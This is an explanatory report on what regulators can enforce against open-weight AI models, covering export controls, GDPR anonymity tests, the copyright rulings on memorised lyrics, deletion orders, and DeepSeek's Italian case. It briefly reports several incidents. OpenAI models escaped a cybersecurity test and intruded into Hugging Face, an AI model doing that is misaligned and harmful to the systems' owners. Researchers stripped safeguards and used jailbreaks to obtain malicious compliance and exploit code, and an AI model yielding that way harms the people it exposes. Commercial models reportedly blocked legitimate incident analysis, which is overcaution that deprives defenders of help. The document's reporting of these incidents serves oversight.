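# What regulators can enforce against an AI model whose weights are public

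## Who can still be ordered to act once weights are public

An open-weight model is an AI model whose developer has published its weights, so anyone can download and run it. Weights are numbers that a computer adjusts repeatedly during training until the model's predictions fit the training data. Large models have hundreds of billions of them. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, a working model consists only of its weights and its architecture, which is the layout of the calculation that uses them.

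American companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI keep the weights of their strongest models private and sell access, while several Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai, publish theirs. Once weights are published, nobody can recall the copies, so a regulator that objects to the model has to find someone it can still usefully order to act. That could be the developer, a company that distributes the model, or someone who runs it, and each controls very different things.

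### What it takes to run a copy

DeepSeek (2025) released its reasoning model R1 on 20 January 2025 under the MIT licence, which lets anyone copy, alter and sell the licensed work as long as the notice stays attached. It also released six smaller "distilled" models, trained to imitate R1's answers. AlternativeTo's *DeepSeek releases DeepSeek-R1, an open-source AI model outperforming OpenAI at lower cost* gives the size of the full model as 671 billion parameters and that of the smallest distilled model as 1.5 billion. A parameter is in effect one number in the weights file.

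Those counts largely determine who can run each model. The DeepSeek page on Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models, lists R1 in an 8-bit format, which uses one byte per number and makes the file roughly 670 gigabytes. A machine has to hold nearly all of it in fast memory to answer at a useful speed. That takes a server with several data-centre chips, which a company can buy or rent. The smallest distilled model needs about 3 gigabytes and fits on an ordinary laptop. Laptops can now run much larger models too. In November 2026 the programmer Willison (2026) reported using Qwen 3.8, which has 27 billion parameters, on his own laptop. Moonshot's Kimi K3 is far larger, with 2.8 trillion parameters, and its weights went online on 27 July 2026, as Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models* records. Few individuals could run it at full size, but many firms could.

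A person can download the weights and run the model with free software, keeping every question and answer on their own machine. The developer then has no account or connection to shut off. BGR reported that someone who runs DeepSeek's model on a laptop gives the company no data, because the laptop never contacts its servers.

In July 2026, Hugging Face benefited from being able to run a model outside its developer's control, after OpenAI models escaped from a cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Uren (2026), in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, describes how its staff tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, whose safeguards blocked the work because the logs contained real attack code. The staff then used GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from Z.ai, on their own hardware to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events. Z.ai could not block this use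 or see the data. An attacker would have the same independence, and Uren cites research from May 2026 in which people quickly and easily removed the safeguards from open-weight models.

A derivative is a new model built from published weights. People can make one by stripping safeguards, fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples), merging two models, or compressing a model so that it fits a smaller machine. Christakis reports in *DeepSeek and the China data question* that a search for "deepseek-r1" on Hugging Face returned over 1,000 derivatives. Each is a separate file, often with a different uploader, so deleting the original doesn't remove any of them.

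A developer can publish a model's weights without disclosing how it made them. The European Open Source AI Index's entry *DeepSeek R1* lists the model's pretraining data as undocumented, apart from DeepSeek's statement that it amounts to 14.8 trillion tokens (fragments of words) in Chinese and English. An investigator who has the complete model may therefore still need the developer's records to learn what went into it.

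### DeepSeek's service and DeepSeek's weights

Most people who have used DeepSeek have never handled its weights. They used a hosted service, which is an app, website or programming interface (API) that connects them to a model on someone else's computers. A question typed into DeepSeek's app in Berlin is sent to China. DeepSeek (2026) states in its privacy policy that it collects, processes and stores personal data there. It names its Hangzhou company as the data controller, which in European law is the party that decides why and how personal data are used.

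Suppose a Berlin hospital downloads R1 and runs it on its own servers. DeepSeek receives no data from the hospital, which decides what happens to its patients' data and is responsible for it. When European and South Korean data protection authorities acted against DeepSeek in 2025, their complaints about data going to China concerned the app and the website, so they would not apply to this hospital.

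DeepSeek's security failings also divide into those of its service and those of its weights. Christakis recounts that in January 2025 the security firm Wiz found a DeepSeek database open to the public, with over a million lines of chat histories and API secrets. That was a fault of the service, and it did not expose the data of people running their own copies. In October 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reported faults in the weights themselves, which it had tested on its own machines. Using 17 well-known jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's refusals, its testers got DeepSeek's models to comply with 94 to 100% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 5 to 12% for the American models tested. Newer models have since come out, but the DeepSeek files CAISI tested have not changed. Anyone who downloads one gets the same weakness wherever they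 run it, and shutting down DeepSeek's service would not fix it.

Derivatives can have faults that the original lacks. According to Christakis, the security firm Protect AI found no vulnerabilities in the official R1 weights, but did find altered versions that could run arbitrary code on the computer that loads them. An order about such a file should go to its uploader or the site that stores it, since DeepSeek did not make it.

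### The parties in the chain

As many as seven parties can be involved between the developer's training run and an answer on a user's screen. One company may fill several of these roles. DeepSeek, for example, developed R1 and also runs a service on it.

| Party | What it controls | What it cannot undo |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Its own service, its own uploads, and whether it publishes the next model | Copies that others hold, and derivatives of them |
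| Hosting platform (Hugging Face, Civitai) | Whether a file stays on its site, and the uploader's account | Past downloads, and copies on other sites |
| Maker of a derivative | Its own altered version | The original weights, and what others build on its version |
| Cloud provider | The computers it rents out, and the customer's account | Copies the customer keeps elsewhere |
| App store | Whether it offers an app, and the app's updates | Access through a browser, and any use of the weights without the app |
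| Deployer (an organisation or person that runs the model for its own purposes or to serve others) | Which model it runs, the filters around it, and who gets access | Output it has already sent out, and other people's copies |
| User | The prompts, and what to do with the results | A text or image that others have already received |

The chain of parties who could be ordered to act is often much shorter. Someone who runs a small model at home is both deployer and user, and uses no cloud provider or app store. After the download, an order could affect only that person, and an authority would first have to learn that they exist.

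Once weights are public, pressure on the developer can affect only future releases. Uren reported in July 2026 that Beijing was considering export restrictions on new open-weight models, while US officials were threatening to put Chinese developers on the Entity List, which restricts American exports to listed firms. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action*, found that Washington had made no such listing by October. Either measure might stop or delay a release, but it would not remove copies that people had already downloaded.

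### A closed model that a government did switch off

The US government showed in June 2026 how much more an order can do when a model's weights are private. On 9 June, Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 for general use and Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, for a small group of cyber defence partners. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that a Commerce Department directive on 12 June barred all foreign nationals from both models, wherever they were, including the company's own employees. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Anthropic cut off everyone because it could not reliably check nationality in real time. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) notes that it did so within hours. Commerce readmitted selected US organisations to Mythos 5 on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June, and access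 returned on 1 July.

The order worked because it went to a single company within American jurisdiction that had the weights. Every answer customers received, including through Amazon, Google and Microsoft, came from computers running under Anthropic's arrangements, so one decision stopped them all. Customers had no copies of the weights. If Anthropic had published the weights on 9 June, others could have copied them before the order arrived by letter three days later.

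The directive was effective in practice, but its legal basis was much less secure. Commerce had used an "is-informed" letter, with which its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can impose a licence requirement on one company immediately, without public rule-making. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) lists the two powers behind the letter as interim controls on emerging technologies and a rule about exports that might serve foreign military intelligence. It explains that this use of them was new because BIS had said in advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely, without transferring the technology or source code, is not an export. A bill then before Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that its sponsors thought BIS lacked that power. One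 of Anthropic's customers sued on 23 June, arguing that the directive exceeded Commerce's authority. But Anthropic had complied on the first evening, and the controls had ended a week after the suit.

It is also unclear how much capability the shutdown kept from anyone. It began with a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code to exploit one. Anthropic later gave the same tasks to other models and found that several, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tested could reproduce the exploit. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result. Still, Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* records that Moonshot released Kimi K2.7-Code under a permissive licence in the week of the ban and that Z.ai published GLM-5.2 days later,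 though it adds that none of this proves parity with Mythos. In its *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), Rep. Liccardo's office asked whether unrestricted open-weight models had the same or similar capability.

### How US export rules treat published weights

Commerce could not simply have sent the same letter about weights already on the internet. The Export Administration Regulations, which BIS works under, exclude technology and software that is already public. As in force in August 2026, eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published* counts unclassified technology or software as published when someone has made it available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination", including by posting it on a public website. R1, free to download under the MIT licence, fits that description closely. A model whose licence forbids passing the file on is a harder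 case. The Harvard Law Review essay suggests that Anthropic might also be able to rely on the exclusion, but that seems a stretch because the company had never released the model's weights.

The same section has two exceptions, one for certain encryption software and one for files that let a 3D printer or similar machine produce a firearm or its frame. Both stay under control even when they are online. Commerce could in principle write a third exception for weights. It could enforce that exception against American uploaders and hosting platforms, but would have little control over copies abroad. The exception would also invite a constitutional challenge, since it is unclear whether weights count as speech, as Vagle (2026) observes in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*. Military technology comes under a separate set of rules, and Centre Law Group's *Publication is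 not a Panacea* warns that putting something online does not by itself remove it from control under those rules.

In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) created an export control category, 4E091, for the weights of certain advanced closed models. King & Spalding's *Department of Commerce Issues Export Controls on Advanced Computing Chips* confirms that the category excluded open-weight models. According to Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, they were excluded because nobody can in practice contain a model's spread after publication. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and BIS formally removed the category on 19 November 2026, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports.

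On the same day, BIS also began requiring exporters to get a licence for advanced chips if they know the chips will go to a data centre that provides large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still work after publication if they act at the right chokepoints. The BIS rule fits that argument because it restricts the supply of chips to cloud providers. It can make a very large model harder to train or to serve to millions of people, but it can't prevent someone from running a 3-gigabyte model on a laptop.

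### Four places where a breach can lie

Which of these parties an authority can usefully order to act depends on whether the law was broken in the training, the weights file, the hosted service or the use. A single case may involve several of these. For example, personal data that a developer collected unlawfully may leave traces in the weights and appear in an answer years later.

The developer is responsible for any breach in training, which happened before anyone downloaded the model. An authority can fine the developer or order it to delete the model. Christakis mentions South Korean precedents for destroying models trained on unlawful data. If the weights were already public, such an order would remove the developer's own copies but not the copies other people had downloaded.

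If the weights file itself is unlawful, for instance because people can extract personal data from it, every copy has the same problem. Hosting platforms, makers of derivatives and deployers may then all have to delete what they hold. An authority can order many more parties to act, but it also has a much heavier burden of proof.

Regulators can most easily end a legal violation when it occurs in a hosted service, as with DeepSeek's handling of European users' data, because the operator can change the service or shut it down. Even then, the weights remain lawful to download and run.

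When someone uses a model unlawfully, the model itself may still be lawful, and every company that handled it may have acted lawfully. For example, someone might use a general image model to make a nude picture of a classmate. The law has to deal with that person or with whoever runs the service that produced the picture, and there is no such service if the person ran the model on their own computer.

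## Deciding whether the weights themselves break the law

An authority that wants a hosting platform or a hospital to delete its copy of a model generally has to show that the file itself is unlawful to hold, since neither took part in the training. European authorities and courts have mostly discussed whether the weights contain personal data and whether they are an unlicensed copy of someone's work. Both questions depend on how much of its training data a model retains.

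### How a model retains a text

A language model learns by predicting each next token in its training data. Most sentences have little lasting effect on the model, because millions of later adjustments dilute their influence. But if a text appears many times, the model can come to predict each next token with near certainty, and it will then reproduce the whole passage. This is called memorisation, and getting the model to output the passage is called extraction.

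Extracting memorised text from a model may take no skill. The law firm Heuking's *GEMA vs. OpenAI* (2025) lists the German hit "Atemlos" among the songs whose lyrics OpenAI's models had memorised. According to Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025), GEMA, the collecting society that sued over the lyrics, argued that the chatbot reproduced them largely word for word in response to simple questions. The model can do this because its billions of numbers together make each word of the lyrics the likeliest to follow the one before, though no separate file in the model contains the song.

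A model can reproduce personal data in the same way. Suppose a woman's name and phone number appear together on hundreds of copied web pages. A model trained on those pages may give her number when prompted with her name. It may also give a wrong number that looks just as plausible, and someone who sees only the answer can't tell whether the number is hers. When Germany's federal data protection commissioner, the BfDI (2025), opened a consultation on the problem, it acknowledged that large language models can reproduce personal information from their training data verbatim.

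### The European test for an anonymous model

The GDPR applies to information about an identified or identifiable person, not to anonymous information. If a weights file contains personal data, then storing, copying or sharing it counts as processing, and every organisation that does so needs a legal basis. The regulation exempts purely personal or household activity, so it probably wouldn't apply to a hobbyist who keeps a copy at home, even if the file contains personal data.

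In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), whose members include the national data protection authorities, answered a request from the Irish authority about when a model is anonymous. Its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) concludes that a model trained on personal data may or may not be anonymous, so an authority has to examine each one.

1. The authority asks what the developer built the model to do. A model fine-tuned on recordings of one person to imitate their voice can't be anonymous, and neither can one meant to answer questions about named people from its training data.
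2. For any other model, it considers two ways in which personal data might come out. Someone could extract the data directly from the weights, or could obtain them by querying the model, whether deliberately or by accident. Both likelihoods must be insignificant for every person whose data went into the training.
3. It judges those likelihoods by all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. Relevant facts include how unusual the training records are, who can get at the model, what other information an attacker could find, what the attack would cost, and the available technology.
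4. It checks the developer's evidence. This covers the choice and filtering of sources, training methods that protect privacy, and tests against known attacks. One such method is differential privacy, which adds noise during training to limit how much any one person's record can affect the result.

If the authority can't confirm from the documents that the developer took effective measures, it may find that the developer has breached its GDPR duty to demonstrate compliance. It can do so even if no one has extracted personal data from the model. Because this finding concerns the developer's record-keeping, a deployer that received the model from someone else could still dispute that its copy contains personal data.

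The EDPB also limits how much a developer can prove by testing. Withstanding well-known attacks shows only that a model resists those attacks, and researchers keep inventing others. The Board expects most models to need a thorough evaluation, both for this reason and because their parameters can preserve information about individuals without containing anything that looks like a record.

### Hamburg's case that weights hold no personal data

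Hamburg's data protection authority had taken the opposite view five months earlier. Its *Discussion Paper* (2024) maintains that large language models store no personal data, so merely keeping one on a server is not processing. People can demand access, correction or erasure for a chatbot's inputs and outputs, but not for the model itself. Nor does unlawful training by the developer make it unlawful for someone else to use the model. On this view, no European authority could use the GDPR to make a hospital delete R1.

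The Hamburg authority's main argument starts from tokens, the pieces into which software cuts text before a model processes it. In the German sentence "Mia Müller hat gelogen" (Mia Müller has lied), the software cuts the name into "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller". The model has no entry for Mia Müller. It has learned, among much else, that "ller" follows "Mü" more often than "he" does, which would make "Mühe" (effort). The authority contrasts this fact about the German language with what the EU's Court of Justice has treated as personal data, such as IP addresses, exam answers and vehicle identification numbers, each of which points to a particular person or something belonging to one.

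This shows that no single token is about Mia Müller, but the same is true of the letters in a typed accusation against her. The deciding factor is whether the parts together give a reader a statement about her. The EDPB likewise considers that information can relate to a person even when someone has encoded it so that the connection isn't apparent, and it mentions model parameters specifically. A&O Shearman's *Baden-Wuerttemberg DPA updates guidance on processing personal data in relation to AI* reports that the authority of another German state, Baden-Württemberg, also accepts that numbers which encode data may identify a person.

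Hamburg's other argument, the better of the two for closed models, is about effort. Under the Court of Justice's case law, a person is identifiable only by means that the law permits and that don't take disproportionate time, money and labour. The Hamburg DPA doubts that extraction attacks meet this standard, because they require expertise and the attacker needs the original training data to check whether an output reproduces that data or is made up. Nasr and colleagues put the cost of their 2023 attack at only 200 dollars, but the authority objects that this sum paid for 25 million queries and left out the researchers' skill and time, as well as the work of comparing the results with nine terabytes of text. It adds that anyone who deliberately breaks through a developer's safeguards may be committing an offence under German law.

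The Swiss law firm Vischer proposed a position between the two. Its *Part 19* (2024) argues that whether a model contains personal data depends on who writes the prompts and who sees the answers, so the same file could be personal data in one office but not in another.

### When anyone can attack the file

Most of the obstacles Hamburg relies on disappear once a developer publishes the weights. Anyone with the file can run as many prompts as they like without a filter, and can read the probability the model assigns to every possible next token, which a chatbot normally hides. The German offence Hamburg cites covers access to specially secured data, and it is hard to see what security a person breaks by running prompts on a file the developer gave away.

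The EDPB tells authorities to consider direct access to the model. It contrasts a model that only employees can use with a public one, which an unknown number of people can attack by unknown methods. An authority may demand much more testing for the public model. The EDPB also notes that measures applied to a model's outputs may do nothing to prevent extraction by someone who has the model. A developer that relied on an output filter to stop its hosted service from revealing personal data would lose that protection in every downloaded copy.

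In July 2026 the Board made the developer's position harder still. The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), a draft open for consultation until 30 October, cover anonymous data in general and mention AI models as one case. The Board accepts that people usually obey the law, so an authority can normally ignore attacks that would be illegal. But it drops that assumption where there is evidence that nobody enforces the ban or that people have broken it in comparable situations. A contractual ban doesn't count as a legal one, so a developer couldn't make its model anonymous with a licence clause against extraction. The Board also warns against assuming that nobody would bother to attack. It expects AI agents to make attacks cheaper and includes criminals and foreign intelligence agencies among the possible attackers.

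The draft makes two other points that matter particularly for published weights. A dataset is anonymous only if the risk is insignificant for everyone in it, so it is not anonymous if even one person's details can be reliably extracted. Anonymity can also lapse as extraction techniques improve. A company can respond by retraining or withdrawing a private model, but a copy of published weights downloaded in 2025 can still be attacked with the techniques of 2030.

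A developer that trained a large model on text from the open web would therefore struggle to show that its published weights are anonymous. An authority would also have difficulty proving that they aren't. Under the draft, an inference about a person counts only if it relies on the data used to build the model and couldn't come from general knowledge. A model's guess at a German's mother tongue, for example, doesn't count. The EDPB suggests comparing results with and without the person's record, but for a language model that would mean training it twice. In another EDPB example, an attack correctly infers one employee's salary from a company dataset but doesn't show whose salary it got right, so it doesn't make the data personal.

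Hamburg's point about checking against the training data therefore still partly holds, especially for R1, whose developer hasn't disclosed what it was trained on. An authority can instead look for details it can check independently, such as a private person's real address. Open weights make this easier because investigators can run as many tests as they like without the developer's permission.

The answer may still differ between holders. The EDPB's draft follows a Court of Justice ruling, *EDPS v SRB*, under which the same information can be personal data for one organisation and anonymous for another. However, if an organisation is likely to pass the data to someone who may be able to identify the people in them, the data count as personal for the sender too. A developer or platform that offers weights to everybody is in that position. A hospital that keeps R1 on an internal server and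 passes it to nobody could argue that the file is anonymous in its hands, but it would have to explain why its own staff couldn't extract personal data from it. An authority therefore has a stronger case against those who distribute a file than against those who only use it.

The European Commission has proposed rewriting the definition to match that ruling. In February 2026 the EDPB and the EU's data protection supervisor expressed what the National Law Review called "marked unease" about the proposal. The more the law's treatment of a file depends on who holds it, the harder it will be to show that the file is unlawful for every holder.

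### Two courts on whether weights are a copy

Under copyright law, the test is whether the file contains a copy of a protected work, and no one has to identify a person. In November 2025, courts in London and Munich ruled on that question a week apart and reached opposite results.

GEMA, which represents more than 100,000 composers, songwriters and publishers, sued two OpenAI companies in Munich over the lyrics of nine songs. The Regional Court decided largely in its favour on 11 November. The judges concluded that GPT-4 and GPT-4o contained the lyrics, because the texts they returned were too long, too complex and too close to the originals for coincidence, as TechnoLlama's *Victory for GEMA in Germany against OpenAI* explains. The court thought it irrelevant that the models held the lyrics as probabilities instead of plain text, since copyright already covers compressed files and other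 forms of storage that look nothing like the original. It was enough that someone could make the lyrics perceptible again.

OpenAI also relied on an EU copyright exception that allows copying for text and data mining, the automated analysis of works to find patterns. Meese (2025) reports in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI* that the court applied the exception to copies made in preparing the training data but not to training the model. On this reasoning, a copy that stays in the model no longer serves analysis and makes it harder for authors to sell their work.

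The court ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the lyrics and to stop storing them on infrastructure in Germany, according to the case summary *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)*. OpenAI must also disclose how it used the lyrics and what it earned from them, and pay damages in an amount to be set in later proceedings. The court dismissed a claim that the chatbot had violated the authors' personality rights by attributing garbled lyrics to them. OpenAI appealed, and the case was still before Munich's Higher Regional Court in the summer of 2026.

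OpenAI's models are closed, so the order covered everything it needed to in Germany. The same reasoning would be far more disruptive for an open-weight model. If a set of weights contains the lyrics of "Atemlos", every copy on a German server is a reproduction, including one held by a hospital. The law firm Härting's *GEMA wins against OpenAI* warns companies that use such models that rights holders can seek injunctions and damages against them too. GEMA would still have to prove its case for each model, since nothing about GPT-4o shows what R1 has memorised. A derivative might need its own test, because fine-tuning or compression can weaken a memorised text.

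In the London case, Getty Images, which licenses photographs, sued Stability AI over Stable Diffusion, an image generator whose weights anyone could download. During the trial Getty dropped its claims about training and copied outputs, the first because it couldn't show that the training had taken place in the United Kingdom. That left its claim of secondary infringement, which means importing or dealing in an article that one has reason to believe is an infringing copy. British law treats an imported article as an infringing copy if making it in the United Kingdom would have infringed copyright. Getty argued that this covered the weights because Stability had made them by copying Getty's pictures. On that argument, it didn't matter whether the weights still contained any of the pictures.

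On 4 November the High Court accepted part of this. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith held that an "article" could be intangible, so a downloadable file could in principle be an infringing copy. But the file must have contained a copy at some point, and Getty accepted that Stable Diffusion's weights stored none of its pictures, so the judge rejected the claim. Getty won only a narrow trade mark point about early versions that had generated images with its watermarks, so the court had no reason to make an order about the weights. Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions* reports that Getty took the copyright point to the Court of Appeal in 2026.

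The two judgments are easier to reconcile than their results suggest. In Munich, the claimant showed that the model could reproduce particular works. In London, the claimant conceded that the weights didn't contain its works and relied instead on how the developer had made them. Both courts looked for a copy inside the weights, and a British claimant who could prove that a model had memorised a picture would have a better argument than Getty had. The judgments do conflict on how a developer's past copying affects other people. If Getty had won, businesses that knowingly imported or distributed the weights could have been liable because of how the weights were trained, even if the model had memorised nothing.

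The Munich court has since extended its approach to music. On 31 July 2026 it ruled largely for GEMA against Suno, whose model generates songs, in a case about six hits including "Daddy Cool" and "Forever Young". Suno may not reproduce certain works or use them for training without permission, though this judgment isn't final either (*KI-Urteil*, 2026). Suno also owes damages (Rath, *Klage der Gema*, 2026). At EU level, an adviser to the Court of Justice has suggested that Google could be liable when answers from its Gemini model infringe copyright (Law360, *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion*). That opinion concerns a service's output, so it gives an authority little help against someone who holds a model's weights but hasn't yet generated anything with them.

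### Orders to delete a model

An authority may be able to make a developer delete its own copy of the weights because of how it trained the model, even if the weights are lawful in everyone else's hands. The EDPB confirms that European authorities have this power. They can fine the developer, temporarily restrict its processing, or order it to erase the data it used unlawfully. If erasing only part of the data isn't possible, they can order it to erase the whole dataset, the model, or both. The order must be proportionate, so the authority weighs the harm to the people concerned against the cost and considers whether the developer could fix the problem by retraining.

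The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) used the same remedy in several settlements between 2021 and 2023. Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app, had used customers' pictures to develop facial recognition and had kept pictures from closed accounts. In 2021 it agreed to delete the models and algorithms it had developed with customers' pictures. In 2022 the diet company WW and its subsidiary Kurbo, which had collected data from children without their parents' permission, agreed to destroy any algorithms derived from those data and to pay $1.5 million. The pharmacy chain Rite Aid, which had used facial recognition to look for shoplifters, agreed in a December 2023 settlement to delete customers' images and any models built from them, and to tell third parties to do the same.

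South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission imposed such an order on a foreign company in January 2025. Kakao Pay, a Korean payment service, had sent data on about 40 million users to Alipay without their consent. Alipay had used the data to build a model for Apple that predicted whether a customer would have enough money to pay. The commission fined Kakao Pay about 6 billion won and Apple about 2.4 billion, and ordered Alipay to destroy the model.

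In all these cases, the companies or a few business partners controlled the models, and none of the companies had published the weights. Deleting the model therefore took away what the company had gained by breaking the law and ended the model's use.

If a European authority ordered DeepSeek to erase R1 and DeepSeek complied, the hospital's copy and the derivatives would remain. The order wouldn't bind the hospital, because the authority would have made no finding against it and given it no chance to respond. The hospital might also have defences that DeepSeek lacks. The EDPB accepts that if the copy is anonymous in the hospital's hands, the GDPR doesn't apply to running it, even if the developer trained the model unlawfully.

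Under the GDPR, a controller that erases data must tell each recipient it disclosed the data to, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. If it made the data public, it must take reasonable steps to inform other controllers that the person concerned has asked for erasure. The EDPB mentions the duty to notify recipients when discussing a developer that passes a model to a deployer. That duty works well enough when the developer has a list of customers. People can usually download public weights without giving the developer their names, so DeepSeek could do little more than post a notice. Rite Aid's duty to inform third parties had the same limit, since it could only write to parties it knew of.

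A public finding against the developer may still have some effect on professional deployers, who could no longer say they had no reason to doubt how the developer trained the model. To do more, an authority would have to open a case against each holder in its territory and show that the file was unlawful in that holder's hands.

### Unlearning and corrected releases

A developer facing such an order may offer to repair the model instead. It can train a new one from scratch without the disputed data, which is reliable but may cost nearly as much as training the original. A cheaper option is unlearning, in which the developer trains the existing model a little further so that it stops producing particular information, while trying to leave its other abilities intact. This is hard to do precisely. The Hamburg DPA notes that developers can't adjust specific parameters without risking the functioning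 of the whole model, and the EDPB describes such techniques only as attempts to remove or suppress personal data. A model may stop giving a phone number in reply to an ordinary question but still give it to someone who tries a different prompt or fine-tunes the weights, and the developer of an open-weight model has to assume that somebody will try.

If the repair works, an authority may decide that deletion is no longer proportionate, and people who download the new version get a lawful file. But old copies stay as they are, and the makers of derivatives would have to rebuild them from the new weights. The correction could even make the old file more revealing, since anyone who has both versions can give them the same prompts and see where the answers differ.

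Under copyright law, GEMA could license the lyrics to the developer on terms that also covered everyone who had already downloaded the model. This would make their copies lawful without anyone having to find them. No equivalent body can give permission for everyone whose personal data a model may have memorised. A corrected release helps those people mainly by giving deployers a replacement. An authority could more easily justify ordering a hospital to delete the old weights if the hospital could install a clean version the same day.

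## Ordering the developer to stop: DeepSeek in Italy, Greece and South Korea

When a hosted service breaks the law, an authority can order the company behind it to stop without taking any action over the model's weights. Data protection authorities in Italy, Greece and South Korea made demands of DeepSeek in the first five months of 2025. The company kept serving Italians after Italy's authority prohibited it from processing their data. It did what the Greek authority asked within a week, and in South Korea it made enough changes to get its app back into the app stores after ten weeks.

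### When the GDPR applies to a company outside Europe

DeepSeek has no office outside China, according to Italy's competition and consumer authority, AGCM (2025). The GDPR can still apply to it, because Article 3(2) covers foreign companies that offer goods or services to people in the EU, even free of charge, or that monitor their behaviour there. According to the regulation's preamble, the company must appear to intend to serve people in the EU, and a website they can open isn't enough to show that.

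DeepSeek therefore had an argument, if a weak one, when it told the Italian authority that it had never entered the Italian market. It later told AGCM that it had run no advertising campaigns in Italy. But it had offered its app in Italian app stores, and people in Italy had accounts on its website. DeepSeek claimed to be outside the GDPR, but Christakis notes that every European data protection authority that considered this claim rejected it.

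Article 27 of the GDPR usually requires a foreign company covered by Article 3(2) to appoint a representative in the EU in writing. Romano, in *Data Sovereignty and AI Regulation*, explains that the representative deals with authorities and users alongside the company or in its place, gives authorities the information they request, and helps keep records of what the company does with personal data. The representative doesn't run the service, so it can't change where the data go.

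If a company has its main European office in one EU country, that country's data protection authority normally leads any cross-border case against it. DeepSeek had no such office, so each national authority could act independently. Eight German state authorities began a coordinated review in February 2025, as heise online's *Data protection authorities initiate proceedings against DeepSeek* reports. The same month, the EDPB extended its ChatGPT task force to help national authorities coordinate their cases against AI companies.

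### Italy's order of 30 January 2025

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, acted first. In late January it received a complaint about DeepSeek from the consumer organisation Altroconsumo, and on 28 January it sent questions to the DeepSeek companies in Hangzhou and Beijing. It asked what personal data they collected, from which sources, for what purposes and on what legal basis, and whether they stored the data in China. It also asked what information they had used to train the model and whether they had scraped any of it from the web. The companies had 20 days to answer, according to D'Ottavio's *The Garante imposes a definitive limitation*.

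DeepSeek replied the next day that it had not entered the Italian market and had no plans to, that it had removed the app from the Italian stores, and that the GDPR did not apply to it.

On 30 January the Garante confirmed that the app was gone from Apple's and Google's Italian stores. But the website still worked, and people who had already registered could log in. DeepSeek was limiting new registrations only because of what it called large-scale malicious attacks. The Garante concluded that DeepSeek was offering its service to people in Italy and issued an order the same day.

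Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025) lists the breaches. The companies had not cooperated with the authority or appointed an EU representative. Their privacy policy, available only in English, did not properly explain what they did with people's data or the legal basis for each use. They also stored the data in China, which the Garante treated as a breach of Article 32, the GDPR's rule on security. This was a careful choice because, as *DeepSeek One Year Later* (Christakis and Raj, 2026) points out, under EDPB guidelines the GDPR's separate rules on transferring data abroad don't apply when a foreign company collects data directly from its users.

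The Garante announced in a press release, *Intelligenza artificiale* (2025), that it was blocking DeepSeek. The order was a "definitive limitation" on processing under Article 58(2)(f), which lets an authority restrict or prohibit a company's use of personal data. It prohibited the two companies from processing the data of people in Italy as part of the DeepSeek service, and it took effect as soon as they received it. The limitation had no end date, although the Garante was still investigating and reserved the right to change its decision. A chatbot can't answer a question without processing it, so in practice the companies could comply only by turning away users in Italy.

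If they disobeyed the order, they risked a criminal penalty under Italian law and a GDPR fine of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever was higher. They could challenge it in an Italian court within 60 days.

The order bound only the two companies. Internet providers had no duty to block the website, and the Garante could not impose one. Longo's *Deepseek, here's how the Privacy Guarantor wants to block it (for real)* reported that the Garante had written to AIIP, an association of internet providers that does not include the largest, such as TIM and Fastweb. The letter gave notice of the breach but did not request any blocking. Italian law requires providers to block sites for copyright infringement and illegal betting, but it had no equivalent for privacy. AIIP said it was open to talks, and in the meantime its members blocked nothing. Italians could still use the website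 and any copy of the app they had already installed. The Garante was considering whether to seek help from AGCom, the communications regulator, or to ask Parliament for a new law.

The order had some effect. Two weeks later, DeepSeek published a new privacy policy with a section for European users that set out GDPR rights and legal bases. This is hard to reconcile with its claim that the GDPR did not apply. But the change Italians were most likely to notice came before the order, when DeepSeek itself withdrew the app from the stores.

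Christakis and Raj found the order still in force in January 2026. The Garante appears to have announced neither a final decision nor a fine against DeepSeek since then, although it has fined other foreign AI companies. It fined OpenAI €15 million in December 2024, and OpenAI appealed. In July 2026 it fined Character Technologies, the American company behind the chatbot service Character.AI, €158,000. According to Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *AI*, the company's breaches included appointing its EU representative late, as DeepSeek had done.

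### A second Italian authority

While the Garante's order was in force, DeepSeek was cooperating with AGCM on a different complaint. AGCM had opened a case on 2 April 2025 because it thought DeepSeek gave users too little warning about hallucinations, the false or invented statements that language models sometimes produce. In September DeepSeek attended a hearing and offered commitments through a law firm in Milan. AGCM published the firm's covering letter with its *PS12942* (2025). On 16 December AGCM made the commitments binding and closed the case without finding an infringement.

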